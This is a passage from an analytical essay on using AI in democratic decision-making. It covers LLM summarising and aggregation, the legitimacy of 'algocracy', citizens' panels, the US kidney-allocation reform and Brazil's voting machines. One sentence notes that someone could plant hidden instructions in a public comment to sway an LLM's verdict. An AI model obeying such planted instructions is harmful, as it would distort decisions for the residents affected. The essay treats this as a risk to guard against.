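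| Transformation | May improve if people read opposing reasons | Depends on whether people also talk | Mostly lost |
| Collective intelligence | Improves if rare points survive | Small gain | Doubtful, as agents may think alike |

Summarising is the most legitimate use of AI because people still make the decisions, but Lazar and Manuali would hold an LLM to a higher standard than a clerk. One model used for every consultation could repeat the same bias each time, whereas the different biases of twenty clerks may partly cancel out.

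They expect little from aggregation because they doubt that politics lacks proposals. Somebody would probably have suggested the bookable minibus without AI. Getting commuters to pay for it is harder, and a well-worded statement does not change what it costs them.

### What losers can accept

Lazar and Manuali's main objection to letting an LLM settle disputes concerns conciliation. It has four steps:

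1. A decision that binds everyone should give the losers a reason to accept it.
2. A fair procedure gives them that reason if they can check how it produced the result.
3. Nobody can check how an LLM turns thousands of opinions into a verdict.
4. An LLM's verdict therefore does not give the losers that reason.

In a majority vote, the wheelchair user can watch the count and see that one side won 52 to 48. If an LLM picks the map, a different random setting might have produced a different winner, and she cannot rule out that someone planted hidden instructions in a comment.

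The third step is too sweeping. If the council published the model, fixed its random settings and let anyone rerun the process, the verdict would be repeatable, though still not intelligible. A simpler solution is to let the LLM draft maps and have residents choose between them by majority vote, which gives the losers a rule they can inspect. The objection therefore applies to an LLM that makes the final choice, and much less to one that helps write the options.

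Defenders of AI dispute the second step because human decisions are opaque too. Nobody can see into a councillor's mind, and Sætra points out that politicians already rely on experts whose reasoning they cannot follow. They judge the experts by results, and could judge AI the same way. Danaher responds, as Sætra reports it, that an existing problem does not excuse a more serious one. Hidden motives are also different from a hidden rule. Residents may never learn why a councillor voted to close the stop, but they know how the councillors' votes became a decision.

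*Rule by Automation* (Sparks and Jayaram, 2022) goes further and argues that automation can make people freer. It starts from the republican idea that a person is unfree if she depends on someone else's arbitrary will, even a kind person's. A police officer who may search anyone on "reasonable suspicion" has this sort of power, and so does a clerk who can grant or refuse a request for a bus stop. A program has no moods and can't be flattered, so Sparks and Jayaram think it could be an ideal public servant, as long as the people's representatives adopt it, it relies only on reasons that everyone can accept, and people can contest its decisions.

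An LLM that nobody can inspect would struggle to meet those conditions. Sparks and Jayaram also point out that a resident who blames an official can make him feel ashamed, which gives her a small but real influence over how he treats her. Even a well-designed program cannot feel shame when she criticises it, and its designers can say they never foresaw her case.

The Dutch benefits scandal shows why it matters that somebody can be held to account. In *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI*, Sorota recalls that automated checks on welfare payments helped lead to false fraud accusations against more than 20,000 families. The scandal contributed to the government's resignation in 2021. Ministers had to answer for the harm, which no program could have done, although their resignation did not undo it.

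Volkov (2025) argues in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* that opacity makes a decision illegitimate only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of duties owed to the public, and that algorithms do not seem to have such duties in the relevant sense. He is probably right about algorithms, but the officials who put them in charge still have duties to the public.

*Beyond transparency* proposes that governments publicly justify the whole system, by standards that people have set through politics, instead of explaining individual decisions. The council could tell the wheelchair user that her stop would have survived with 40 more passengers a day. That would explain her case, but she would still depend on experts for the explanation and learn nothing about whether the system is fair. Under the paper's proposal, the council would have to publish who gains and who loses from the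 new network, and residents could challenge the standard as well as the result.

This answers part of the losers' objection, because people can sometimes accept a decision without tracing every step. It helps less if the same people always lose. Lazar and Manuali admit that a persistent minority has weaker reason to accept even a majority vote. But with elections, residents of the estates can try to win over some commuters before the next vote. Sorota argues that explaining a decision doesn't stop it from being imposed. A program with the same goal and similar passenger data will keep closing the residents' stops, however well its decisions are explained.

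### Sending robots to the gym

Audrey Tang, in remarks transcribed on SayIt, compares leaving deliberation to AI with "sending our robots to the gym to lift weights for us", which would make no one fitter. Tang was describing the Habermas Machine as a simulation in which digital twins deliberate. But people in DeepMind's experiments with the machine still wrote their own opinions and critiques, so the comparison fits digital representatives better.

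One argument against handing politics to AI is that taking part in politics develops abilities that are part of a good life, and nobody can develop them for someone else. On this view, people in a society that leaves politics to AI lose a chance to develop those abilities, however good the decisions are.

Sætra questions the first claim, which goes back to Aristotle's description of humans as political animals. Some scholars think Aristotle ranked the philosopher's life above the politician's. Most people also do little in politics now, and many might prefer more money and leisure. Sætra also suggests that AI could increase participation. If politics dealt only with fundamental values, more people could understand it, and they could help design the algorithms. His example is WeBuildAI, a project in which people helped shape the algorithm for a service that transports donated food. The project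 made the service more efficient and made its results seem fairer.

Two years later he was less impressed by this kind of participation. Sætra, Borgebund and Coeckelbergh (2022) discuss the same project in *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms* and warn that letting people take part in coding is a "hollow form of democratization" unless it connects with something like deliberation. They argue that democracy also needs leadership, organised groups and open conflict, which a table of preferences does not include.

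One weakness of the gym comparison is that people lift weights for the exercise, whereas a city runs buses so that residents can get to work or to hospital. Someone who needs dialysis three times a week might happily give up every public meeting for a reliable service. Participation may be good in itself without outweighing everything else, so the argument shows that people would lose something valuable under AI rule, but not that AI rule would be illegitimate.

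In *The Perfect Politician*, Lechterman considers a related loss. People who govern themselves can see their society as their own work, and might feel alienated from one that AI had made for them, even if it served their interests. He admits that it is unclear how much this matters, and that many people might accept this loss in exchange for a large reduction in injustice.

Tang's comparison is more worrying if people need political fitness to keep control of AI. Sorota describes clerks who rarely overrule an algorithm, partly because their employer discourages it and partly because they have forgotten how. Citizens who had not argued about a bus map for twenty years might also be unable to tell when the program had gone wrong. Even an instrumentalist should care about that, because a program that has produced good results for ten years could still start producing bad ones.

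### Who gave it the right?

Estlund's point about bosses leads to the most direct objection:

1. To govern people is to make decisions that they have to obey.
2. Knowing best does not give anyone the right to do this, but the people's permission can, if they keep control.
3. An AI that decides well therefore has no right to govern until the people grant it.

Suppose the city's best transport planner, who has never been wrong, closes a bus stop without asking the council. The closure may be wise, but she had no right to make it. An instrumentalist could reply that people ought to obey a passer-by who directs traffic away from a crash, even though nobody appointed him. But the passer-by acts because there is no time to ask, and his authority ends when the police arrive, whereas the council has time to ask its residents.

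Lechterman doubts a seemingly more direct argument for the same conclusion, that a ruler violates equality by standing above everyone else. He imagines an "algocrat" that has read everything and governs by its own judgement of justice. It might not create a social hierarchy, because it would not live among people or demand privileges. He concludes that a consistent instrumentalist would be morally obliged to hand over power to such a system if it could overcome bias, hacking and manipulation.

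The algocrat escapes the equality objection only if no person holds power through it. Sætra notes that putting AI in power also gives power, in a sense, to its creators, and in 2022 he and his co-authors warned of an oligarchy of companies with the data and computing power. Residents have a human superior if a company or a mayor can adjust the algocrat, but removing everyone's ability to adjust it would leave them with a ruler they cannot control.

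The Spanish philosopher Daniel Innerarity doubts that an AI could make good political decisions at all. He argues that machines and people decide differently, and that people are better at the part of politics that is truly political. The choice of w is a small example. There was no correct value for the program to find, so part of the residents' authority is to decide what counts as a good network.

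Danaher uses "algocracy" to mean a system in which algorithms organise the information behind decisions and so constrain how people can take part, not one in which computers seize power. People may remain formally in charge but understand too little to know when to overrule the system.

Danaher thinks legitimacy depends on both procedures and results. If only results mattered, a court could treat witnesses cruelly whenever that produced more accurate verdicts, and if only procedure mattered, a respectful process could justify a disastrous decision. Algorithms may improve results while leaving people less able to take part in decisions or understand them. He thinks it would be wrong simply to resist algorithms and lose their benefits, but he doubts that people can find a satisfactory way to accommodate them. On this account, the public may gradually lose control through many purchases of useful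 systems, without voting to give it up.

Advocates can reply that voters don't have firm control over elected politicians either. Lazar and Manuali accept that politicians often represent voters badly, and that a well-designed AI agent might follow a person's preferences more faithfully. This is a good reason not to compare AI with an ideal parliament. But voters can remove a politician who fails them, and politicians know it, so voters have control even over politicians who don't represent them faithfully.

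A better reply accepts that authority comes from the people, and adds that they can therefore vote to give some of it to an AI, just as elected parliaments give central banks the power to set interest rates. The objection then rules out only giving AI power without such a vote.

### If voters could not change their minds

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes argued that people who create a sovereign authorise everything it does and cannot later withdraw their consent. Sætra cites him as holding that a government could be legitimate without continued participation. By that standard, one referendum would be enough to make rule by AI legitimate. *Erasing Agonism* (2026) argues that rule by algorithm suppresses contestation even more than Hobbes's sovereign would.

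The electorate also changes. Suppose everyone in the city votes, 60 per cent approve the program, and each year 2 per cent of voters die or move away and newcomers replace them. If supporters and opponents leave at the same rate, then:

share of voters who once said yes = 0.6 × 0.98^years

This is about half the electorate after nine years and 36 per cent after 25. Thomas Jefferson made a similar calculation in 1789 and told James Madison that every constitution and law should expire after 19 years.

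Few countries have taken Jefferson's advice, and people obey plenty of laws they never voted for. Sparks and Jayaram explain that the philosopher Niko Kolodny even sees an advantage in inherited laws, because the dead cannot be anyone's social superiors. But the living can repeal those laws. Their silence may count as consent while they have a realistic way to object, but it means little when they do not. A referendum could therefore give an AI authority at the start, but could not keep it legitimate for long if later voters had no practical way to end the arrangement.

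Some constitutions are deliberately hard to change, usually on the grounds that they protect people from whoever holds power, for example by guaranteeing elections. A permanent grant of power to an AI would use the same legal protection to shield the AI from the people it governs. The case for making the grant hard to reverse also gets weaker as the AI performs better, because voters would have less reason to dismiss it.

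A legal right to revoke the arrangement might not be enough. The Five Star Movement was free to leave Rousseau but then had trouble contacting its own members. If the bus council dismisses its planners and a supplier holds the passenger data, residents could vote to end the arrangement and then find that nobody can draw up the next timetable. Voters would also need reliable evidence of how well the program was working, which they might not get if the program produced all the figures.

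A leader who benefited from the system might refuse to switch it off. The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (2025) argues that a liberal state depends on disagreement and resistance among its own officials. City staff can refuse a mayor's order to ignore a referendum, but if a program ran the city, there might be too few staff left for their refusal to matter.

The council could reduce these risks by having the program's authority expire every four years and return to residents unless they vote to renew it. The council would have to keep its own copy of the data and enough planners to draw up a rival map and timetable before each vote. This would use up some of the savings, but residents would have an alternative if they voted no.

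## Is the trouble with democracy one that AI can treat?

The case for AI in democracy assumes that institutions work badly partly because they cannot take in what millions of people think. Some political scientists disagree, and think democracies suffer mainly from conflicts of interest, distrust, and the decline of the parties, unions and associations that used to settle conflicts through bargaining. If they are right, even a program that accurately reads every comment on a city's bus map will do little to change the city's politics.

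### Democracy as an information system

Schneier and Sanders describe democracy as "an information system for turning individual preferences into group policy decisions". In *AI Has a Democracy Problem*, Virginia Eubanks (2025) objects that people form their preferences while they govern themselves, so a system has no finished set of preferences to collect. Officials also reshape policies as they carry them out. For example, a bus driver who waits for a wheelchair user still crossing the road is in effect interpreting the timetable.

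Eubanks also accuses Schneier and Sanders of assuming that disagreements will disappear once everyone has good data. The accusation is too strong, because a system for combining preferences is needed only where preferences differ. Her point about how preferences form is harder to answer. She observes that attitudes to smoking and seat belts have changed, and that norms sometimes change surprisingly fast. AI proxies trained on people's earlier views would have kept voting for the old norms.

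Alpert (2026) makes a similar complaint about Noveck's book in *Can AI save democracy?*, arguing that the book treats democracy's troubles as a supply problem, as if institutions with better data would correct themselves. Alpert thinks the real trouble is a crisis of trust, which better processing cannot repair. In Alpert's view, a bus route improved by an algorithm is "still a bus route nobody asked for", and citizens want to feel that officials made the decision with them.

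Some distrust does come from poor processing, though. A resident who has written to the council three times about a broken bus shelter without a reply has good reason to distrust it, and software that sent her letters to the right desk would remove that reason. The same software would not help a neighbour who got polite replies and then watched the council do the opposite. Alpert accepts that AI can improve public services, especially in cities, but gives no evidence of how common each kind of distrust is.

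### Losers who keep playing

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Hahrie Han have developed the objection furthest. In Farrell's *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow* (2025), a companion to their joint paper, he writes that many people in AI would prefer "a version of democracy that gets rid of the politics". Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People take part in politics mostly as members of groups, and they work out what they want inside those groups.
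2. The groups compete for power, so every decision leaves some of them as losers.
3. Losers accept defeat if they have a reasonable chance of winning later.
4. Parties, unions, churches and movements last from one contest to the next, so they can bargain over several contests at once and persuade their members to wait.
5. A mini-public disperses when its work is done, so it can add to these organisations but cannot replace them.

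The third step comes from the political scientist Adam Przeworski, and a little arithmetic shows how it works. Suppose the estate residents have just lost the vote on the bus map. Winning a later vote would be worth 1 to them, their chance of winning each year is p, and they value a win next year at a fraction d of a win now. Then:

value of staying in the game = p × (d + d² + d³ + …) = p × d / (1 − d)

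If d is 0.9 and the residents have a 40 per cent chance of winning each year's vote, staying is worth 3.6. If they could get something worth 2 by blockading the depot until the council gave in, they would do better to wait for the next vote. But if their chance of winning falls to 10 per cent, staying is worth only 0.9, and the blockade looks better. Distrust has the same effect, because if the residents think the commuters would ignore a vote they lost, the residents' own chance of gaining anything by voting is close to zero.

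On this account, a better summary of comments helps only if it improves the losers' prospects, which it could do if it led councillors to the bookable minibus. A residents' association that can deliver 600 votes at the next election would improve those prospects more reliably.

Farrell and Han's main example is ISAIAH, a coalition in Minnesota that includes churches, 46 Muslim centres and community organisations, childcare providers and rural groups. When the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, progressive Christians in the coalition were furious, while its Muslim members and some rural members supported the ruling. Leaders from each group had met every month for years to negotiate their differences, and after difficult discussions they decided to stay together. The next year the coalition helped to pass a large package of social legislation, although its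 allies had a majority of only one in the state senate.

This is one success, described largely by the director who led it, and many coalitions break up under less strain. Farrell and Han also acknowledge that strong associations can do great harm, as when they helped the Nazis to power in Germany. Many people also don't belong to any organised group. If the wheelchair user has no association to speak for her, a random draw might include her when bargaining between organisations would not.

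Farrell and Han suggest that something like the Habermas Machine might still help a coalition's factions find a common purpose, and that an AI that openly took one side might be more useful to them than a neutral one. They worry more about campaigns that use AI to send each voter a different appeal. A candidate could win over commuters and estate residents by making each group promises that the other didn't know about, and the majority would then split over the first decision about buses.

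### A kidney reform read two ways

Between 2004 and 2014, Americans rewrote the rules that decide who receives a kidney from a dead donor. Two sides of the argument about AI and democracy now cite this reform for opposite purposes. Tessler and colleagues present it as an example of good public deliberation whose "only serious limitation" was that it took 20 years, and ask readers to imagine the same process done quickly. Farrell and Han say it took a decade and that the long dispute created the community that could accept the result.

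The shorter figure is right. Both papers draw on David Robinson's *Voices in the Code*, which covers 2004 to 2014. In a talk for Data & Society, Robinson described "a 10-year saga" that ended when the new rules replaced the old ones on 4 December 2014. Stanford HAI's *Evolution of an Algorithm* (2020), a report of an earlier seminar, dates the start to 2003, making it eleven years at most.

More than 100,000 Americans are waiting for a kidney, and a national computer program matches them with about 15,000 transplants a year. Under the old rules, the program often gave young donors' kidneys to elderly patients, and old kidneys to young patients who would later need another. The planners' first idea was to give each kidney to whoever would gain the most years of life from it. A separate organisation simulated the effects. Robinson explains in Hendrix's *Voices in the Code* (2023), a transcript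 of a panel discussion, that the share of kidneys going to people in their twenties would have risen from 7 to 23 per cent, and the share going to people in their fifties would have fallen by about half.

At a public meeting in Dallas in February 2007, Clive Grawe, a 54-year-old traffic engineer with an inherited kidney disease, objected that the plan would send him to the back of the queue because he had looked after himself and kept his kidneys working into middle age. Other patients and advocates also called the plan unfair, and the planners dropped it. They then proposed matching most kidneys to patients of a similar age, but the government argued that this would break the law on age discrimination.

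The rules they finally adopted were a compromise. The best fifth of kidneys go first to the patients likely to live longest, and waiting time counts for much more in allocating the rest. Waiting time used to start when a doctor put a patient on the list, which favoured people with good access to health care. The planners changed it to start when the patient begins dialysis, and the gap between Black and white patients' chances of a transplant narrowed after the change. In the Russell Sage Foundation interview *RSF Author David G. Robinson Discusses His New Book*, Robinson says that nobody got exactly what they wanted, and that democracy at its best is "a hot mess" that ends in a compromise people can live with.

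Some of those ten years seem wasted. The planners spent about half of them on the first idea, and a lawyer or a current language model could probably have spotted the age discrimination problem in an afternoon. The delay harmed patients by prolonging rules that used kidneys badly. The simulation let people without medical training see what the first plan would do to them, and AI could now produce such forecasts for many more proposals and explain them in plain language.

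Robinson had expected planners to collect opinions that the public already held, but he concluded from the debate that "participation creates opinions", because people gradually changed each other's minds about what was fair. Even a perfect summary of everyone's views in 2004 would not have contained the agreement of 2014. AI could have shortened the time between proposals, but it is much less clear that it could have helped surgeons and patients trust each other sooner.

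Later events partly support Farrell and Han. The ten-year debate had hardly touched geography, although a patient's chance of a transplant depended heavily on which zone they lived in. In November 2017 Miriam Holman, a New Yorker who urgently needed a lung, sued over the zones, and within days the transplant network dropped them for lungs. When it later did the same for livers and kidneys, hospitals that expected to lose organs sued to stop it. A rule made without years of bargaining may well meet more resistance, although these hospitals might have sued anyway. But Holman's lawsuit also counts somewhat against the idea that a lasting public will raise the questions that matter. This public met for ten years and left out one of the largest sources of unfairness, which the network took up only after a single patient sued over a different organ.

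### The European Citizens' Panels

The philosopher Cristina Lafont worries about mini-publics for a different reason. Their members start out resembling everyone else, but they change their minds as they learn and argue, so they may no longer think as the public does. If their conclusion takes effect, everyone else has to defer to it without having heard the arguments. Lafont calls this a shortcut, and writes that "Empowering the few is hardly ever a way of empowering the many." She does not object to mini-publics that try to convince the public instead of deciding for it.

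Oleart and Palomo Hernández, who regard AI mediation as techno-solutionism, add that mini-publics are depoliticising because citizens attend as individuals, while the parties, unions and campaigns that could fight for their conclusions stay outside. Using AI to include 10,000 people instead of 100 would add participants without making them any more organised.

Their evidence comes mainly from the European Citizens' Panels, which the European Commission has held since late 2022. In a 2023 panel on studying and training abroad, the organisers used the image generator DALL-E to create portraits of imaginary people whom the policy should help. Several portraits showed women of colour, who were mostly missing from the panel.

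That spring the Commission also brought together 150 people from across the EU for three weekends to discuss virtual worlds, the simulated environments that some companies call the metaverse. Petit and Oleart (2026) observed all three weekends and describe them in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*. The Commission asked what should guide the development of "desirable and fair virtual worlds", but not whether Europe should develop them at all. A director from the carmaker Renault spoke as an expert, and the organisers showed the company's promotional video without critical comment. An improv comedy troupe answered participants' questions alongside the experts. On the last weekend, one participant was still asking what the metaverse was.

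In 2024 the Belgian government held a similar panel on AI with 60 citizens. The organisers were concerned that participants had been very critical of AI in the early sessions, and changed the experts for the last one to "re-balance" the discussion. Petit and Oleart call both panels "citizenwashing", or giving the impression of acting for citizens without seriously considering what they say. They argue that the panels built support for policies that already suited large technology companies.

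Petit and Oleart's account of how the organisers ran the panels is detailed and rather damning, but their reading of what the citizens produced is less reliable. They find that only one of the 23 recommendations on virtual worlds mentioned binding legislation and only one mentioned penalties. But the panel's final text, *Developing fair and desirable European Virtual Worlds* (2023), also asks for a colour-coded door at the entrance to each virtual world, showing what data the company collects. It says that this should be mandatory and that "we need new regulations" to achieve it. Petit and Oleart cite the same recommendation for its concern about companies' competitiveness, which it does include, but not as its main demand. Another recommendation is that any AI used to police virtual worlds should be publicly owned, and that "No private company can be in charge."

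The citizens' demands lost most of their force after the panel ended. The European Commission's *European Citizens' Panel on Virtual Worlds* (2023) names five recommendations that the Commission's new plans would address, on funding, forums for companies and researchers, teacher training, health research and European leadership. The five do not include the compulsory door, the publicly owned AI or the penalties. The Commission's later *Laying the Groundwork for Concrete Action* claims that all 23 recommendations "directly inspired" its strategy, but the follow-up to the compulsory door is a project that is writing a code of conduct.

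The Commission's partial defence is that it chose actions within the EU's powers and budget, and that existing laws on data protection and online platforms already cover some of what the citizens wanted. Even so, the pattern suggests that participants can resist a narrow briefing better than Petit and Oleart allow, but have much less control over what officials do afterwards. Using AI to translate faster or group the proposals more neatly would not have changed the question or the follow-up.

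### The French climate convention

President Macron made a much stronger promise to a mini-public in France. After the Yellow Vest protests, he agreed to a citizens' convention on how to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40 per cent from their 1990 level by 2030 in a socially just way. He said he would pass its proposals on "without filter", either to parliament, to a referendum or straight into regulations. From October 2019 to June 2020, 150 people chosen by lot worked out 149 proposals.

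He rejected three proposals almost at once, including a tax on dividends and a lower speed limit on motorways. Parliament weakened many others. For example, the citizens wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train could make the journey in under four hours, but the 2021 law set the limit at two and a half. A promised referendum on putting the climate into the constitution never took place, because the two houses of parliament could not agree on the wording. When the members met again to grade the government's response, they gave it an average of 3.3 out of 10.

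Farrell and Han take the convention as a sign that this approach fails in practice. Like the Brexit petition, it also shows that governments can fail to listen for reasons other than a lack of capacity. Ministers declined to carry out many of the 149 proposals because of cost, opposition from industry or their own disagreement, and the citizens had no party or union behind them to make refusal politically damaging.

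Defenders of mini-publics can also cite the convention. Activists had campaigned for it, its members then founded an association to defend their proposals, and in 2021 tens of thousands of people marched for a stronger climate law. The law that passed fell short of what the citizens asked for, but it restricted short flights and began to ban landlords from letting the worst insulated homes. A temporary group chosen by lot therefore partly became the kind of lasting public that Farrell and Han want, though it wasn't strong enough to get its proposals passed in full.

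Ireland shows what can happen when stronger organisations take up a mini-public's work. In 2017 a citizens' assembly of 99 members recommended that Ireland legalise abortion. A cross-party parliamentary committee examined the recommendations, campaigners on both sides argued about them for months, and in 2018 about 66 per cent of voters approved the change in a referendum. Lafont's objection does not apply, since the whole electorate made the decision. But the result was not due to the assembly alone, because public opinion had been moving towards legalisation for years and the Irish constitution required a referendum.

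### Who pays for the tools

Some of the best-known work on AI and democracy comes from companies that sell AI to governments and therefore have an interest in whether those governments regulate it. Google DeepMind built and tested the Habermas Machine. In 2023 OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 each for experiments in what it called democratic inputs to AI, and Landemore advised the programme. Fishkin's laboratory at Stanford has worked with technology companies on forums where members of the public discuss AI agents. The forums use the laboratory's own AI-assisted platform.

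In its call for proposals, which Farrell quotes, OpenAI sought a "broadly representative group" to discuss questions such as when an AI should criticise public figures. The company said the results were not intended to be binding, at least for now. Farrell points out that the suggested questions were ones the AI companies found a nuisance, and did not include who decides when to release a new model or who gets the money. The consultation therefore left out the more important decisions.

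Farrell does not put this down to hypocrisy, and says that many people who work on AI and democracy sincerely believe in it. He explains the appeal with an idea from the political theorist Hanna Pitkin. If an assembly represents the nation as a map represents a country, its job is to give accurate information about what people think. Engineers are used to making small, imperfect copies of large things, so they see this as a problem they can solve. But nobody has authorised the assembly's members to act for them, and the members do not answer to anyone afterwards. A company or a president can therefore consult the assembly and then do something else.

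Companies could fairly reply that they did not have to consult anyone. An experiment that gives an AI company some idea of what the public wants is better than none, as long as the company does not present the results as public consent. Landemore, despite having advised OpenAI, has said that AI companies' incentives are badly out of line with the common good.

None of this proves that funding has changed any results. Petit and Oleart look for influence in how organisers frame a subject, run the sessions and use the outcome. Their interviews with organisers and catalogue of the experts are good evidence that the virtual worlds panel heard a narrow range of views. But they had no comparison panel, so they cannot tell what the same citizens would have recommended after a broader briefing. They also accept that a panel may agree with existing policy for good reasons.

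Organisers could test whether framing affects a panel's recommendations. The virtual worlds panel had 12 working groups, so the Commission could have chosen six at random to also hear from trade unions and digital rights groups, and given those six the option of advising against public support for virtual worlds. If they had asked for many more binding rules than the other six, that would have shown that the usual briefing was shaping the results. With only 12 groups, the test would detect only a large difference, so organisers would need to repeat it over several panels to find a smaller one.

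Testing the software is easier. A council could give the same public comments to models from several companies and to one that anyone can download and inspect, then compare the summaries on subjects where the companies have a stake, such as whether to tax data centres. If each company's model consistently played down criticism of that company, that would be strong evidence of influence. Medical researchers similarly compared drug trials paid for by manufacturers with independent ones, and found that the manufacturers' trials reported favourable results more often. AI mediation has had too few independent experiments for such a comparison.

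Public ownership would remove some of these worries. Polis is free software, the British government has published the code for Consult, and Schneier and Sanders want governments to provide AI as they provide schools and roads. A contributor to Boston Review illustrates why ownership matters with a sales chatbot that pushes customers to spend more because the company that built it wanted more money. The contributor also quotes Morozov's view that "'Democratic AI' requires actual democracy", and the European panels support this view. The panels belonged to a public institution, but that institution still chose the question, the experts and the recommendations it would act on. If the bus council ran Polis on its own computers, no company could interfere with the results, but the council could still leave the estates' bus stops off the agenda.

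## When is the charge of techno-solutionism unfair?

If a council runs Polis well but leaves the estates' bus stops off the agenda, the council is at fault. A critic who blames Polis makes much the same mistake as a solutionist, because both focus on the tool instead of the people who control it. Critics of AI in democracy can make other mistakes too, and better technology will answer some of their objections.

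### A charge that can fit anything

Morozov's concept had opponents from the start. Castro (2013), in *Evgeny Morozov is Not Impressed*, takes solutionism to mean the belief that the world needs fixing, and argues that Morozov is therefore criticizing nearly everyone. This is unfair to Morozov, who objected to recasting complicated situations as neat problems, not to solving problems. Castro was writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that wants governments to use technology more.

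Castro does better with an example from Morozov's book. Morozov likes the idea of a radio that sounds worse as the household uses more energy, and says it isn't solutionist because it creates a problem instead of fixing one. Castro replies that the radio is meant to make people notice how much energy they use, like many other gadgets that use feedback to change behaviour. Both descriptions are accurate, so the concept gives no clear way to decide whether the radio is solutionist.

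Powell finds a similar difficulty in Morozov's other target, "internet centrism", the habit of treating the internet as a model for everything else. Morozov can hardly discuss what is distinctive about the internet without opening himself to the same criticism. She thinks he grants technology a great deal of power while criticising it, even in his stronger argument, about solutionism. She would like him to consider power more seriously.

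A loose charge of solutionism is also hard to refute. Suppose the bus council buys software to sort its comments. If the software misses an important objection, a critic can say that technology was never the answer. If it catches every objection, the critic can say that it has distracted the council from the real problem. Either reply may be right, but a critic who would object whatever happened is not relying on evidence. A fairer critic would make a prediction that could fail, such as that the council will not change its plan however many objections the software finds. That prediction would be wrong if the council moved a route because of a comment.

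### Compared with what?

In 1969 the economist Harold Demsetz criticised what he called the "nirvana" approach, which compares an existing arrangement with an ideal one and treats every difference as a failure. Critics of AI do this when they compare the Habermas Machine with a well-run assembly where neighbours talk face to face. Few councils hold such assemblies, so the realistic alternative for most residents is an online form, and someone who works nights may have no alternative at all.

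Advocates make the opposite mistake when they compare AI in an experiment with democracy in real life. Lazar and Manuali point out that participants in these experiments are privileged, rather like jurors, because they discuss questions that mostly don't affect them and nobody pressures them. They suspect that any method, including ordinary representative democracy, would look attractive under those conditions.

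A fair comparison can still set a higher standard for AI than for people, as Lazar and Manuali do. A council can hold a clerk, but not a model, responsible for a bad summary, and developers can work directly on a model's faults.

The critics' own remedies need the same scrutiny. Goñi (2025) observes that deliberation researchers often treat technology as the solution to the problems of citizen participation, while technology researchers often treat participation as the solution to the problems of technology. It would also be solutionism if a housing agency held a workshop about its algorithm, recorded that tenants took part, and kept using the algorithm unchanged.

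Institutional reforms can go wrong too. Political scientists have generally found that compulsory voting narrows the gap in participation between rich and poor. But *Compulsory Voting Can Increase Political Inequality* (Cepaluni and Hidalgo, 2016), which used data on 140 million Brazilians, found that the policy made turnout more unequal in Brazil.

### How voting machines changed Brazil's health budgets

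Brazil also provides the best evidence that a purely technical change can shift power. In 1991, 23 per cent of Brazilian adults could not read or write a simple note, yet the paper ballot for the state legislature required voters to write down a candidate's name or number. In São Paulo in 1998, 1,265 candidates ran for the state legislature alone. Where people voted on paper, about a quarter or more of the ballots did not count, because voters had left them blank or written something that matched no candidate.

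The electronic machine that replaced the paper ballot has a small screen and a keypad like a telephone's. A voter types a candidate's number, sees the candidate's name, party and photograph, and confirms or starts again. If the number is wrong, the machine displays a warning. The electoral authority introduced the machines mainly to make counting faster and cheaper, and the head designer later called the fall in uncounted votes "a surprise".

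Fujiwara (2015), in *Voting Technology, Political Responsiveness, and Infant Health*, measured what happened next. In 1998 there were not enough machines for everyone, so the authority sent them only to municipalities with more than 40,500 registered voters, apart from four states that used them everywhere. Municipalities just above and just below that line had similar incomes and levels of education, and those in the same state had the same candidates. A comparison of the two groups therefore isolates the effect of the machines:

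effect = share of votes that counted just above the line − share just below it

About 90 per cent of votes counted just above the line and 78 per cent just below it, a difference of 12 percentage points. Turnout was the same on both sides. There was no gap in 1994, when everyone voted on paper, or in 2002, when everyone used machines. The effect was 15 to 18 points where more people were illiterate and 9 to 11 points elsewhere.

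Voting machines could shift power by making more poor people's votes count. Suppose 1,000 people vote, half of them poor, and the poor cast 160 of the 220 invalid ballots. They then have 340 of the 780 valid votes, or 44 per cent. If machines make 120 more votes valid, 100 of them from poor voters, the poor have 440 of 900, or 49 per cent. Left-wing parties did seem to gain from the machines, though Fujiwara is less certain of this result.

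Poorer Brazilians rely mostly on public health care, and state governments pay for almost 30 per cent of it. To find out whether the new votes affected spending, Fujiwara compared states that switched to machines sooner with those that switched later. If 80 per cent of a state's voters lived above the line, 80 per cent switched in 1998 and the other 20 per cent in 2002. If the machines raised health spending, it should have risen a lot in that state after the first election and a little after the second. The reverse should have happened in a state where only 20 per cent switched in 1998.

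Health spending followed this pattern. A complete switch to machines raised the share of a state's budget spent on health by 3.4 percentage points over eight years, an increase of about a third. Overall spending did not clearly change, so the money probably came from other parts of the budget. Among mothers who had not finished primary school, the share with at least seven prenatal visits rose by about 7 percentage points, and the share of newborns weighing less than 2.5 kilograms fell by about half a point. Fujiwara found no such effects for better-educated mothers.

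The estimate for prenatal visits is imprecise, and Brazil has only 27 states to compare. Fujiwara also accepts that cuts elsewhere may have offset some of the benefit. But something unrelated to the machines could explain the results only if it had favoured the early states after 1998 and then the late ones after 2002, which seems unlikely.

The machines shifted power because Brazilian law already required officials to count valid votes and allocate seats accordingly. Politicians who wanted to keep those seats therefore had a reason to care about the people who cast the votes. Fujiwara leaves open how much existing politicians changed their policies and how much voters elected different politicians. Online votes in Ontario had a similar legal effect, but internet voting removed only a small obstacle for people who mostly voted already. The obstacle in Brazil was large and affected the least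 educated most.

It would have been unfair to call Brazil's electronic voting machines solutionist in the 1990s, because the uncounted votes were a technical problem. A critic could easily have made the charge, since the machines left the parties, the electoral system and the schools as they were, and officials wanted them to speed up the count. The critic might have said that Brazil should teach its citizens to read instead. That would have been worth doing, but children starting school then would not have voted for about a decade.

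### Which objections will better models answer?

Some objections to AI concern how well it performs, and others would apply even if it performed perfectly.

| Objection | Would a better model help? | What else would help? |
|---|---|---|
| It makes errors | Yes | Current, official sources |
| It loses minority views | Partly | Reports that keep rare concerns |
| It predicts people's wishes badly | Partly | Asking people before their votes count |
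| Nobody authorised it to decide | No | Permission that people can withdraw |
| Officials ignore the output | No | A duty to act or give reasons |
| Its owner can steer it | No | Public control, disclosure and audits |
| People's interests conflict | No | Bargaining, compensation or a vote |

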